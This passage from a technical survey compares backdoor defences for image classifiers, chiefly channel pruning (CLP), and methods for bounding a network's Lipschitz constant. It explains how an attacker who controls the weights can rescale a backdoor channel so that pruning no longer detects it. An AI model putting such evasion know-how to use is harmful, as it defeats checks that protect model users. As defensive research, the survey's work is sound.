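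Another experiment tested three poisoning rates. After pruning, the clean-label attack had success rates of 2.84%, 5.96% and 10.04%. The 10.04% figure appears under a poisoning rate of 10% in the table but 1% in the text. The table's labels for 1% and 10% are probably swapped, because its "1%" results largely match the main experiment, which used 10%.

### Later tests

Independent results are much less favourable. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, also tested CLP on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with u = 3 and a 10% poisoning rate. The table compares the results after pruning:

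| Attack | Accuracy, Zheng and colleagues | Attack success, Zheng and colleagues | Accuracy, Iwahana and colleagues | Attack success, Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.46% | 1.38% | 91.30% | 33.10% |
| Trojan | 93.54% | 2.06% | 83.97% | 1.19% |
| Blended | 94.07% | 1.90% | 90.09% | 30.46% |
| IAB | 92.78% | 9.88% | 90.18% | 7.39% |
| WaNet | 94.06% | 0.56% | 10.23% | 100.00% |

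In the WaNet case, CLP destroyed the network's normal function and left the backdoor in place. The pruned network had an accuracy of about 10% on ten classes and an attack success of 100%, which means that it assigned almost every image to the target class.

The two groups used different training procedures and triggers. For BadNets, Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower as the trigger, while Zheng and colleagues used a 3 by 3 pattern. These differences seem to affect which channels have high scores, even when the architecture and the type of attack are the same.

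On other datasets and networks, CLP failed in different ways. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, it left an average attack success of 51.96%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average attack success to 1.84%, but also reduced accuracy from 62.16% to 52.56%. Part of this loss may come from using u = 3 instead of the 5 that Zheng and colleagues chose for this dataset, since a lower threshold removes more channels. With the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 9.77%, but accuracy dropped from 92.20% to 50.41%.

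CLP did less well in a test involving two of its developers, Li Liu and Jianze Li. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied CLP to 16 combinations of attack and dataset. A defence counted as successful if it brought attack success below 20% while lowering accuracy by less than ten percentage points. CLP succeeded in two of the 16 cases. On CIFAR-10, attack success after pruning still averaged 75.02%.

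These tests used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet18 that places batch normalization before each convolution. Users need to adapt the published code for architectures such as PreAct-ResNet or VGG, as rkteddy notes on the accompanying page, *Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. In a PreAct-ResNet, the first normalization of a block usually acts on the sum of two branches, so folding it into the preceding convolution, as in an ordinary ResNet, would produce the wrong scores.

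The architecture may explain many of the failures. On an ordinary ResNet18, Lin and colleagues found that CLP reduced the success rate of BadNets from 94.80% to 9.02% and of IAB from 92.96% to 1.66%. But the architecture can't explain all of the failures, because Iwahana and colleagues also used ordinary ResNets. On VGG19 with batch normalization, CLP reduced the success rate of one attack from 93.83% to 14.61% but barely affected Trojan, which succeeded 99.70% of the time.

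*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences, tested PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. In most cases, attack success after CLP rose with the poisoning rate. Its explanation is that a higher rate probably involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes them harder to remove without losing accuracy. The limit on how many channels can exceed the threshold would have the same effect.

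Results for competing defences also depend on the test conditions. *TARE* (2026), which studies how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, concludes that whether a defence removes a backdoor depends on the test case as well as the method. In one experiment with a ResNet-18, changing only the amount of clean data available to a defence changed its reported loss of accuracy by about four percentage points. Zheng and colleagues gave the competing methods 1% of the training data, whereas Lin and colleagues gave most of them 5%, so the rankings in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

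### When backdoor channels don't have the highest norms

CLP can only work if the channels that carry the backdoor have unusually high scores and the network can do without them. Iwahana and colleagues found cases where each condition failed. On GTSRB, BadNets still succeeded 92.98% of the time after pruning, while accuracy fell only from 95.08% to 93.74%. CLP had mostly removed channels that neither the backdoor nor normal classification depended on. On Tiny ImageNet, CLP stopped BadNets but reduced accuracy from 61.98% to 35.09%, so it had also removed channels that the network needed.

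They also compared the channels that different defences selected with those that had the highest trigger-activated change in the layer before the classifier. Of the existing methods, only reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which uses clean images, was relatively consistent, but it did poorly on Tiny ImageNet when the comparison covered only the top few channels.

A backdoor may not have any channels of its own. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied clean-label attacks on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It removed the least active neurons from the second-to-last layer until accuracy on clean data had fallen by four percentage points. The backdoors survived, with attack success falling by at most 28 percentage points and often not at all. The paper attributes this to the network having to learn the trigger with the same neurons it uses for normal images. The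 test selected neurons by activity, not norm, but shared neurons are a problem for any method that removes whole channels. They may also be one reason CLP had the narrowest range of thresholds against the clean-label attack.

An attacker who controls the weights can also lower a channel's score without changing what the network computes. Suppose a channel inside a residual block has a score of 8, while the others in its layer have scores near 1. The attacker divides the channel's folded weights and bias by 8, and multiplies the next convolution's weights applied to this channel by 8. Since ReLU(x/8) = ReLU(x)/8, the two changes cancel. The channel's score is now 1, and its true Lipschitz constant has also fallen to an eighth, so even calculating that constant exactly would no longer identify the channel. The scores in the next layer may rise, but if they rise by similar amounts in many channels,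 the threshold there rises too.

### Defences that use more than the weights

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) say that finding and removing backdoor neurons effectively is an open problem. Many newer methods rely on how the network behaves or changes during training, not on its stored weights alone.

Lin and colleagues' method, OTBR, needs no real images but does run the network. It trains a copy of the network to perform badly on random noise with random labels and measures how much each neuron's weights change. The neurons that change most on noise also tend to change most when the same procedure uses poisoned images. OTBR removes the 5% of neurons that change most on noise from the original network.

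In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, this pruning step reduced attack success below 5%, but accuracy fell to between 41% and 85%. OTBR therefore matches the neurons of the pruned and original networks and averages their weights. This restored accuracy to between 85% and 92% and kept attack success below 10%. The full method succeeded in all 16 cases, whereas CLP had succeeded in only two of them. It took about 3 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 8 for CLP.

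Several recent defences use clean images. Iwahana and colleagues use 5% of the training data to find, for each class, the smallest change in the last layer's features that would move all the images into that class. A class that requires an unusually small change is probably the attacker's target. They then retrain the network to classify images correctly despite this change. On ResNet-18, the average attack success rate fell to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on GTSRB and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet.

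*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) learns which weights to remove by generating possible triggers from clean images. It tries to find weights that can reproduce the backdoor on their own and whose removal eliminates it. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) first trains the network to separate the target class more clearly from the others. It then removes the channels associated with that class that changed most during this training.

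CLP is still used as a comparison method because it needs neither data nor retraining. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests it alongside other defences on models that process both images and text, applying the defences only to a component called the adapter.

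## Bounds that take several layers together

The product bound is usually too high even when every layer's norm is exact. Several methods get smaller upper bounds by analysing neighbouring layers, or the whole network, together. They take much more computation, and most have only handled small convolutional networks.

### Why the product of exact norms is too high

Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product bound is too large because the two layers amplify different directions.

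The activations in between also matter. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. The norm of the first matrix counts a change in both hidden units when x changes. Only one of them is active at a time, so the hidden layer changes by at most 1 per unit change in x, instead of √2, and that change reaches the output through a single weight of 1.

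### Rescaling before multiplying

A cheap remedy for the first problem is to rescale the hidden units before computing the norms. For a ReLU network and a diagonal matrix D with positive entries,

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂D) · ReLU(D⁻¹W₁x)

The rescaled network computes the same function, but ‖W₂D‖ · ‖D⁻¹W₁‖ depends on D. Every choice of D gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the lowest one and stop at any time. In the first example, D = diag(2, 0.5) turns both matrices into the identity and lowers the bound from 4 to 1. For |x|, no choice of D gives less than 2, because rescaling doesn't change which units are active.

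In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a fully connected digit classifier with three layers and a width of 100. The product bound fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. They also show that the rescaled product is valid for activations other than ReLU with slopes between −1 and 1. The method would work for a convolution if all the pixels of a channel shared one factor, because the rescaled layer would still be a convolution.

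### Searching over activation patterns

Suppose a network has one hidden layer and a single output that adds up the hidden units, and let w_i be the weight vector leading into unit i. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the vectors w_i of the active units. If the vectors w_i are linearly independent, each possible subset of units is active at some input, so the exact Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum over all subsets.

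Finding the best subset is hard in general. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, used networks of this kind to prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers of weights. They reduced a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, to computing this constant.

Their own method, SeqLip, searches the activation patterns between two neighbouring layers at a time. If the network has only two weight matrices, the bound is

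largest value of ‖W₂ · diag(s) · W₁‖ over all s with entries between 0 and 1

where s lists the slopes of the hidden units. For |x|, the product inside the norm is s₁ − s₂, so the bound is 1, which is exact. It is also exact for the two diagonal layers.

A deeper network has too many patterns to search jointly. SeqLip therefore writes each matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where U and V contain the singular vectors and Σ the singular values. It gives √Σ to the activation layer before W and √Σ to the one after it. The first and last matrices have only one neighbouring activation layer, which receives all of Σ. Each activation layer then has its own small problem:

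factor = largest value over s of ‖S_next · V_nextᵀ · diag(s) · U · S‖

Here S is Σ or √Σ. Multiplying the factors gives a bound that is never higher than the product bound. But the splitting loses information. If we insert an identity layer between the two diagonal layers, both factors are 2 and SeqLip gives 4 again.

The gain depends on how well the activations can align one layer's strongest output direction with the next layer's strongest input direction. If the two directions are random and all the other singular values are negligible, Scaman and Virmaux show that each activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π in wide networks. With five layers of weights and four activation layers in between, this would be π⁴ ≈ 97. In trained networks the gain is smaller:

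| Network | Product bound | Greedy SeqLip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutions, MNIST digits | 174 | 86 | 2.0 |
| 5 convolutions, MNIST digits | 790 | 335 | 2.4 |
| 7 convolutions, MNIST digits | 12,141 | 3,629 | 3.3 |
| 10 convolutions, MNIST digits | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁵ | 5.4 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 3.62 × 10⁷ | 5.45 × 10⁶ | 6.6 |

The SeqLip numbers in the table are estimates. An exhaustive search is practical only up to about 20 units per layer, so for these networks Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which can miss the worst pattern. On networks small enough to check, its result was within 1% of the true maximum. For AlexNet and the convolutional networks, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Both AlexNet figures may be too low by a factor of eight because they don't account for the overlap between max-pooling windows.

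Even a complete search leaves a large gap between the bound and the true Lipschitz constant. On a fully connected network with ten layers and a two-dimensional input, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463. A grid search, which comes close to the true constant when there are so few inputs, gave 17.1.

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search over patterns with a convex optimisation problem. Its method, LipSDP, uses only the limits on the activation function's slope, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU.

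Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and two inputs that differ by d. Let e be the difference this causes in the outputs of the hidden units. The slope limits mean that e_i lies between 0 and (W₁d)_i, which we can write as a quadratic inequality:

e_i · ((W₁d)_i − e_i) ≥ 0

Now give each hidden unit a weight t_i ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and look for an L such that for all vectors d and e

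‖W₂e‖² + 2 · sum over i of t_i · e_i · ((W₁d)_i − e_i) ≤ L²‖d‖²

The sum can't be negative for any d and e that the network produces. Leaving it out therefore gives ‖W₂e‖² ≤ L²‖d‖², and L is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the condition becomes

```
[ −L² I       W₁ᵀT       ]
[  T W₁    W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T    ]   has no positive eigenvalue
```

L² and the multipliers appear only linearly in this matrix, so minimising L² under the condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle in polynomial time.

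For |x|, the matrix is

```
−L²      t₁       −t₂
 t₁    1 − 2t₁     1
−t₂      1       1 − 2t₂
```

Setting L = t₁ = t₂ = 1 and multiplying by the vector (d, e₁, e₂) from both sides gives

−d² − e₁² − e₂² + 2de₁ − 2de₂ + 2e₁e₂ = −(d − e₁ + e₂)²

This is never positive, so L = 1 is a valid bound. The Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, so no smaller bound is valid and LipSDP is exact here.

LipSDP can't do worse than the product bound. If every multiplier equals t = ‖W₂‖², then

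‖W₂e‖² + 2t e·(W₁d) − 2t‖e‖² ≤ 2t e·(W₁d) − t‖e‖² ≤ t‖W₁d‖² ≤ ‖W₂‖²‖W₁‖²‖d‖²

so the product of the norms always satisfies the condition, and the solver can only improve on it. With the Python library CVXPY, the whole calculation takes a few lines:

```
t, rho = cp.Variable(W1.shape[0], nonneg=True), cp.Variable()
T = cp.diag(t)
M = cp.bmat([[-rho * np.eye(W1.shape[1]), W1.T @ T],
             [T @ W1, W2.T @ W2 - 2 * T]])
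cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(rho), [M << 0]).solve()
bound = rho.value ** 0.5
```

Solvers stop within a small tolerance, so a strict certificate also has to check the eigenvalues of the final matrix.

Deeper networks add a row and column of blocks for each hidden layer. *ECLipsE* (2024) describes two valid versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer is faster but uses the same multiplier for a whole layer, so it can't compensate for differences in scale between neurons. For the two diagonal layers, separate multipliers of 0.25 and 4 give a bound of exactly 1, while the best shared multiplier is 2.125 and gives a bound of 2.125.

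The inequality requires an activation that acts on each number separately. Some networks designed for certification instead use MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives suitable inequalities for MaxMin and two related activations, GroupSort and Householder.

### A faulty version, and the missing biases

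The original paper had a third version, LipSDP-Network, which isn't valid. It allowed T to have off-diagonal entries, which link pairs of neurons, and was supposed to give the lowest bounds. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* credits *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) with the correction.

A small network shows what goes wrong:

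f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The faulty version of LipSDP links pairs of neurons, which assumes that the slope limits also apply to the difference between two neurons. Both neurons here receive the same change in input, so under this assumption their outputs would have to change equally. But when x is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, so only its output changes. If T has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, the matrix is zero for L = 0, and the faulty version gives a bound of 0, which would mean that the network is constant. With a diagonal T, LipSDP gives the correct value of 1.

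If we change the second neuron's bias from −1 to 0, the network becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. LipSDP still returns 1, because the biases don't appear in its matrix, so its bound has to cover every network with the same weights. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with d hidden units where changing only the biases moves the true constant between zero and a value proportional to d.

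They also give an example with two units in sequence, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero, but the product bound is a million. LipSDP can't do better here either, because a small positive bias in the second unit would make z fall a million times as fast as x rises, over a very short interval.

### Splitting a convolutional network into pieces

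For a convolution, W₁ and W₂ are layer matrices, and the LipSDP matrix has one row for every input pixel and every hidden value. A hidden layer with 64 channels of 56 by 56 pixels adds 200,704 rows. Standard solvers need memory proportional to the square of the number of rows and time proportional to at least the cube. In *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, Sulehman and Mu (2024) limited their problems to 1,400 rows on a computer with 120 gigabytes of memory.

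They stay below this limit by dividing the network into groups of consecutive layers and cutting each group's output image into a d by d grid of tiles. Each tile depends only on a patch of the group's input, so LipSDP can process the tiles separately and in parallel. They then multiply the groups' bounds to bound the whole network.

The largest network they tested has five convolutions with five channels each, followed by two dense layers, and classifies CIFAR-10 images. Their bound for it was 1.48 × 10⁶, about 250 times lower than the product bound of 3.73 × 10⁸, and took 445 seconds to compute. For a smaller network trained on MNIST, their bound took 864 seconds and was only slightly lower than the product bound, at 65.84 compared with 91.31.

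These results aren't guaranteed bounds, because the rule for combining the tiles is wrong. Sulehman and Mu add the fourth powers of the tiles' constants and take the fourth root. Their proof treats the input patches as if they didn't overlap, but neighbouring patches usually share pixels. For example, a 2 by 2 kernel of ones applied to a 3 by 3 image without padding produces four output pixels. If each output pixel is a tile, each tile has a constant of 2, so the rule gives 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83, which is less than the layer's norm of 3.

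Adding squares and taking the square root would give a valid bound, which is 4 in the example. In general, this correction raises the result by a factor of at most √d for each group of layers, so it might remove only part of the gain on the CIFAR-10 network. However, that gain is far larger than those of the strictly valid methods on convolutional networks.

### Convolutions as dynamical systems

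The GLipSDP method, from *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, relies on a convolution applying the same operation at every position. It treats the layer as a system that processes the image pixel by pixel and stores the recent pixels that are still needed. One small inequality about a single step is then enough to handle the whole image.

For example, the kernel (1, 1) adds each pixel to the one before it, so the system only has to remember the previous pixel. At every position,

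2x_i² + (x_i + x_(i−1))² ≤ 2x_(i−1)² + 4x_i²

because the square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares. Now add up this inequality over a row surrounded by zeros. The first term on each side has the same total, so the two cancel and leave

‖output‖² ≤ 4‖x‖²

The bound is 2, the peak of the kernel's frequency response. In one dimension, a solver can always find the exact peak by choosing the coefficients of the remembered pixels (here there is one coefficient, also equal to 2). An image needs separate memories for the two directions, and the bound can then be higher than the peak. The bound is valid for any image size, with or without zero padding.

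The size of the matrix in the inequality depends on the number of channels and the kernel size. For a 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, followed by a ReLU, the matrix has 384 rows. With 512 channels it has 3,072 rows, and the coefficients of the remembered pixels alone account for about a million unknowns. The inequality is therefore still hard to solve for layers as wide as the last ones in ResNet18.

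GLipSDP links the layers through matrices that say how to measure distances between them, and it optimises all of these matrices together. For fully connected networks this gives the same bound as LipSDP. The paper reports these results for convolutional networks, computed on a laptop:

| Network | Product bound | GLipSDP | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 423.7 | 201.5 | 2.1 | 126 s |
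| 2 convolutions, 2 dense layers, MNIST | 16.06 | 7.04 | 2.3 | 909 s |
| 4 convolutions, 3 dense layers, MNIST | 1.62 × 10⁷ | 5.56 × 10⁵ (split) | 29 | 2,659 s |
| 18-layer residual network, MNIST | 7.82 × 10⁸ | 3.62 × 10⁸ | 2.2 | 98 s |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 4,876 | 3,183 | 1.5 | 152 s |
| 6 convolutions, 2 dense layers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 × 10⁷ | 1.21 × 10⁷ (split) | 1.4 | 8,729 s |

"Split" means the full problem ran out of memory, so the result is a product of bounds on parts of the network. The residual network is the deepest in the table, but it has only 16 channels throughout, compared with 64 to 512 in ResNet18.

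Part of the remaining looseness comes from treating images as two-dimensional systems. Applying the original LipSDP separately to the full layer matrices of each main branch in the residual network lowered the bound to 9.78 × 10⁷. This is 3.7 times lower than GLipSDP's bound, but it took 21.5 hours to compute instead of 98 seconds. On a network with two convolutions and eight channels, GLipSDP was more than 5,000 times faster than LipSDP and gave a somewhat higher bound.

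### One layer at a time

ECLipsE also replaces the large matrix with smaller ones, but it solves for the layers one after another, starting at the input. Suppose that the matrix X measures distances before a dense layer with weights W, so that the squared length of a difference d is dᵀXd. After the layer and a ReLU, any diagonal T with nonnegative entries gives a new measure Y:

Y = 2T − T W X⁻¹ Wᵀ T

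eᵀYe ≤ dᵀXd

The second line holds for every pair of inputs, so if Y is invertible, it can serve as the X of the next layer. For |x|, starting with X = 1 and T = I gives (e₁ + e₂)² ≤ d². The left side is the squared change in the output, so the bound is exactly 1. In a deeper network, a scheme like this must fix each T before processing all the later layers, so its bound can be higher than LipSDP's.

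On the three-layer digit classifier, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.88 from ECLipsE in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer. The product bound was 26.78, about 1.5 times as large, and rescaling alone achieved more than half of the reduction in about a tenth of the time. Bias against ECLipsE is unlikely, since both of its developers co-wrote the paper. For networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, Kuang and colleagues report that the gap between rescaling and the semidefinite methods almost disappears.

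This network is fully connected. For a convolution, W would be the full layer matrix and Y would have a row for every output value, so the memory needed for a single wide layer remains a problem.

### Replacing the constraint with an eigenvalue

Eigenvalue reformulations such as EP-LipSDP avoid the semidefinite solver. The LipSDP condition says that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M must not be positive. A program can therefore minimise

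L² + c · max(0, largest eigenvalue of M)

with ordinary gradient steps. If the constant c is large enough, the minimum is the same as in the original problem. This is called an exact penalty.

The program may stop at a point where the largest eigenvalue is still slightly positive. With one hidden layer, the result is easy to repair. If the eigenvalue is ε, then

‖W₂e‖² ≤ L²‖d‖² + ε(‖d‖² + ‖e‖²) ≤ (L² + ε(1 + ‖W₁‖²)) · ‖d‖²

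because ‖e‖ is at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖d‖. The square root of the last factor in brackets is a valid bound.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, point out that the penalty method still has to decompose a matrix covering all the neurons, which takes time proportional to the cube of their number. An iterative method that finds only the largest eigenvalue would need less, since it could multiply by M using ordinary and transposed convolutions.

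To train networks on data as large as ImageNet, ul Abdeen and colleagues split the condition into one inequality per layer and check each in a random low-dimensional subspace. For a layer with weights W, the inequality only requires τI − WᵀW to have no negative eigenvalue. The smallest such τ is ‖W‖², so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the product bound again, and the split loses LipSDP's advantage over it. The random subspace adds a further risk, because an inequality that holds there may fail in other directions. The method can still keep the norms low during training.

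*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that LipSDP and its variants generally remain much less scalable than the product bound. Scalability is also a problem when a neural network controls a machine. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that semidefinite conditions for such systems typically grow with the total number of neurons. They reduce the condition to one whose size depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers, but still rely on a separate method to bound the earlier layers.

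### Training networks to have a tight product bound

Kuang and colleagues instead change the network to make the product bound tighter. They replace each activation with the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of the pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares always add up to 1, so they are never both zero. A bias only shifts the wave, and the next layer's weights can produce the same shift by mixing the cosine and the sine. The hidden layers therefore need no biases, and the norms of the weight matrices include the effect that biases would have had.

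They trained such networks with a limit on the product bound and compared them with four other designs for Lipschitz-limited networks, including two based on semidefinite conditions. The new design had the lowest classification loss at most of the limits they tested. Its product bound takes no longer to compute than that of an ordinary network, but the method can't tighten the bound for a network that is already trained.

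## How data-free bounds compare with what is measured on inputs

The sensitivity measured on real images is nearly always far below the data-free bound. For a small network the gap may be a factor of three, and for a ResNet50 it is about 40 orders of magnitude. Some of the gap comes from loose bounds, and some may come from sensitive inputs that nobody has tried. The gap matters much less in networks whose layers all have norm at most 1, because training can adapt the network to the bound.

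### Three ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest empirical estimate takes two images x and x′ and computes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

One method estimates the Lipschitz constant by dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs, and taking the largest ratio over many pairs. A second method computes the Jacobian at each image and takes its spectral norm, which measures the network's sensitivity to very small changes in that image. A third method searches for inputs that make either the ratio or the spectral norm as large as possible.

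Like any estimate from samples, all three can only understate the global Lipschitz constant. The ratio for a pair is also at most the largest Jacobian norm on the straight line between the two images. The earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), rises only between 0 and 1, so the pair −1 and 2 has a ratio of 1/3, while the Jacobian at 0.5 has norm 1. But the Jacobian is zero at both −1 and 2, so a Jacobian estimate from those two points would be zero.

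In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) estimated the Lipschitz constant from Jacobian norms because comparing pairs of inputs gave worse estimates. Two photographs are usually far apart, so the ratio of output change to input distance averages the network's sensitivity over a long distance. However, each Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh calculate that processing all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network. They also warn against using the average Jacobian norm, which can be far below the largest.

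Searching for inputs with a large Jacobian norm is difficult because the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so the gradient of its norm is zero almost everywhere. A program can instead adjust a pair of inputs to increase the distance between their outputs relative to the distance between the inputs, or start from images already altered to fool the network. Khromov and Singh tried altered images on CIFAR-10, but they raised the estimate only marginally.

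### What a gap can mean

The gap between a bound and an estimate is the product of two errors:

bound / estimate = (bound / true constant) · (true constant / estimate)

If a bound is 100 times the estimate measured on inputs, that ratio alone doesn't show whether the bound is 100 times too high, the estimate is 100 times too low, or each is off by a factor of 10.

The second factor can be large even if the bound is exact. Suppose a network's output includes the term 1000 · ReLU(p − 2), where p is the value of one pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no image activates this term and no measurement on images will detect it. But if the rest of the network is much less sensitive, the whole network's Lipschitz constant over all inputs is about 1,000.

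*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs a less artificial case, for networks that combine orthogonal weight matrices with batch normalization in training mode. The proof compares a batch of almost linearly dependent inputs with a very close batch that is exactly dependent. The layers gradually spread the first batch out in all directions, but they can't do this to the second because no layer can raise the rank of a batch. The outputs therefore end up a fixed distance apart, however close the two batches were at the start. In the proof, that starting distance shrinks exponentially with depth, so the Lipschitz constant must grow exponentially with depth.

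Rotating both batches gives infinitely many more such pairs, but random sampling would almost never find one, because a random batch is rarely so close to being dependent. The result doesn't apply to a finished network, because its normalization factors are fixed.

### From a toy problem to ImageNet

Khromov and Singh first compared data-free bounds with values measured on inputs for a problem small enough to check. They trained a fully connected ReLU network to separate three overlapping clusters of points in a square, with both coordinates between −5 and 5, until it classified every training point correctly.

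| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points across the square | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

The sensitivity measured at the training points was only 6% lower than the value found by dense sampling, while the product bound was 2.7 times that value. Almost all of the gap between the training-point estimate and the bound therefore came from the looseness of the bound. Khromov and Singh attribute the accuracy of the training-point estimate to the network being steepest near the boundaries between classes, which pass close to training points.

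For larger problems they define an effective Lipschitz constant, the largest sensitivity on the data distribution and in its neighbourhood. To test how well training images estimate it, they added the test images and random weighted averages of training and test images. For fully connected networks on a one-dimensional version of the MNIST digits, the new estimate stayed much closer to the original one than to the product bound.

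For a ResNet50 measured at 200,000 ImageNet images, the product bound exceeded the largest Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude during training. The bound was already about 10²⁷ before training began. A gap of 10⁴⁰ spread evenly over 50 layers is a factor of 6.3 per layer.

The gap might be this large because the images miss inputs where the Jacobian norm is much higher. To test this, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and mixed them with each other. For a ResNet18, they compared the Jacobian norms at a million of these mixtures with those at all the ImageNet training images. The mixtures had larger norms, but the distribution shifted by less than a factor of two.

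This is good evidence that the network doesn't become drastically steeper in the space between photographs. It provides little evidence about images with a patch of unusual colours, a backdoor trigger or strong noise, because every mixture lies between existing images. Dense sampling worked in two dimensions, but it is infeasible for ImageNet inputs, which have 150,528. A grid with only two values per dimension would have about 10⁴⁵³¹³ points.

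Most of the 40 orders of magnitude probably still come from looseness in the bound, because the layers' worst directions are unlikely to line up. But nobody knows the exact constant of a network this size, so how much each of the two causes contributes is a matter of judgement. Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower estimate is much more faithful than the bound, but they are referring to the effective constant, which can't be used to certify every image within some distance.

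### The gap reported for small networks

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) reports that even tight bounds are 20 to 50 times the actual Lipschitz constant. However, it takes the actual constant to be the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over pairs of test images, which is only a lower bound on the true constant. The tighter bound apparently comes from LipSDP.

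| Network and pairs | Product bound | Tighter bound | Largest ratio | Gap, product | Gap, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, shuffled pairs | 2,041.6 | 800.5 | 18.91 | 108 | 42 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, all pairs in each batch | 997.5 | 406.7 | 27.93 | 36 | 15 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, shuffled pairs | 733.2 | not reported | 2.25 | 326 | |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, all pairs in each batch | 727.1 | not computed | 19.28 | 38 | |

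The range of 20 to 50 is therefore based on two comparisons, whose gaps are actually 15 and 42. Both use fully connected networks, because the tighter bound required too much computation for the convolutional network.

The choice of pairs appears to have a large effect on the largest measured ratio. In the last two rows, the product bounds differ by less than 1%, so the two networks may be identical or nearly identical, but the largest measured ratios differ by a factor of almost nine.

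The largest measured ratio also increases with the number of pairs. It averaged 7.12 for batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images (1,225 pairs per batch) and 17.90 for batches of 2,000 images (about two million pairs). The values level off as the batches grow. Bose interprets this as convergence to the true constant, but the maximum over pairs from a fixed test set can only converge to the largest ratio in that set. The true constant may be much higher, particularly since the ratio for two images averages the network's change over the long distance between them.

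Bose describes two ways to turn a convolution into a matrix, the layer matrix and an "unrolled" weight matrix, but does not specify which one produced the published convolutional bounds. The unrolled matrix is the reshaped kernel, whose norm can be lower than the layer's norm. If Bose used it, the correct product bounds and the gaps would be larger than those published.

### What a loose bound leaves of a certificate

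For a margin M and Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is M / (√2 · L), so overestimating L by some factor shrinks the radius by the same factor. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the example of a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary ResNet-56 classifies with a margin of 10.2, although a perturbation of norm 0.07 in the right direction reduces that margin to zero.

That perturbation also provides an empirical estimate of the Lipschitz constant. No valid certificate for this image can exceed 0.07, so

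L ≥ 10.2 / (√2 · 0.07) = 103

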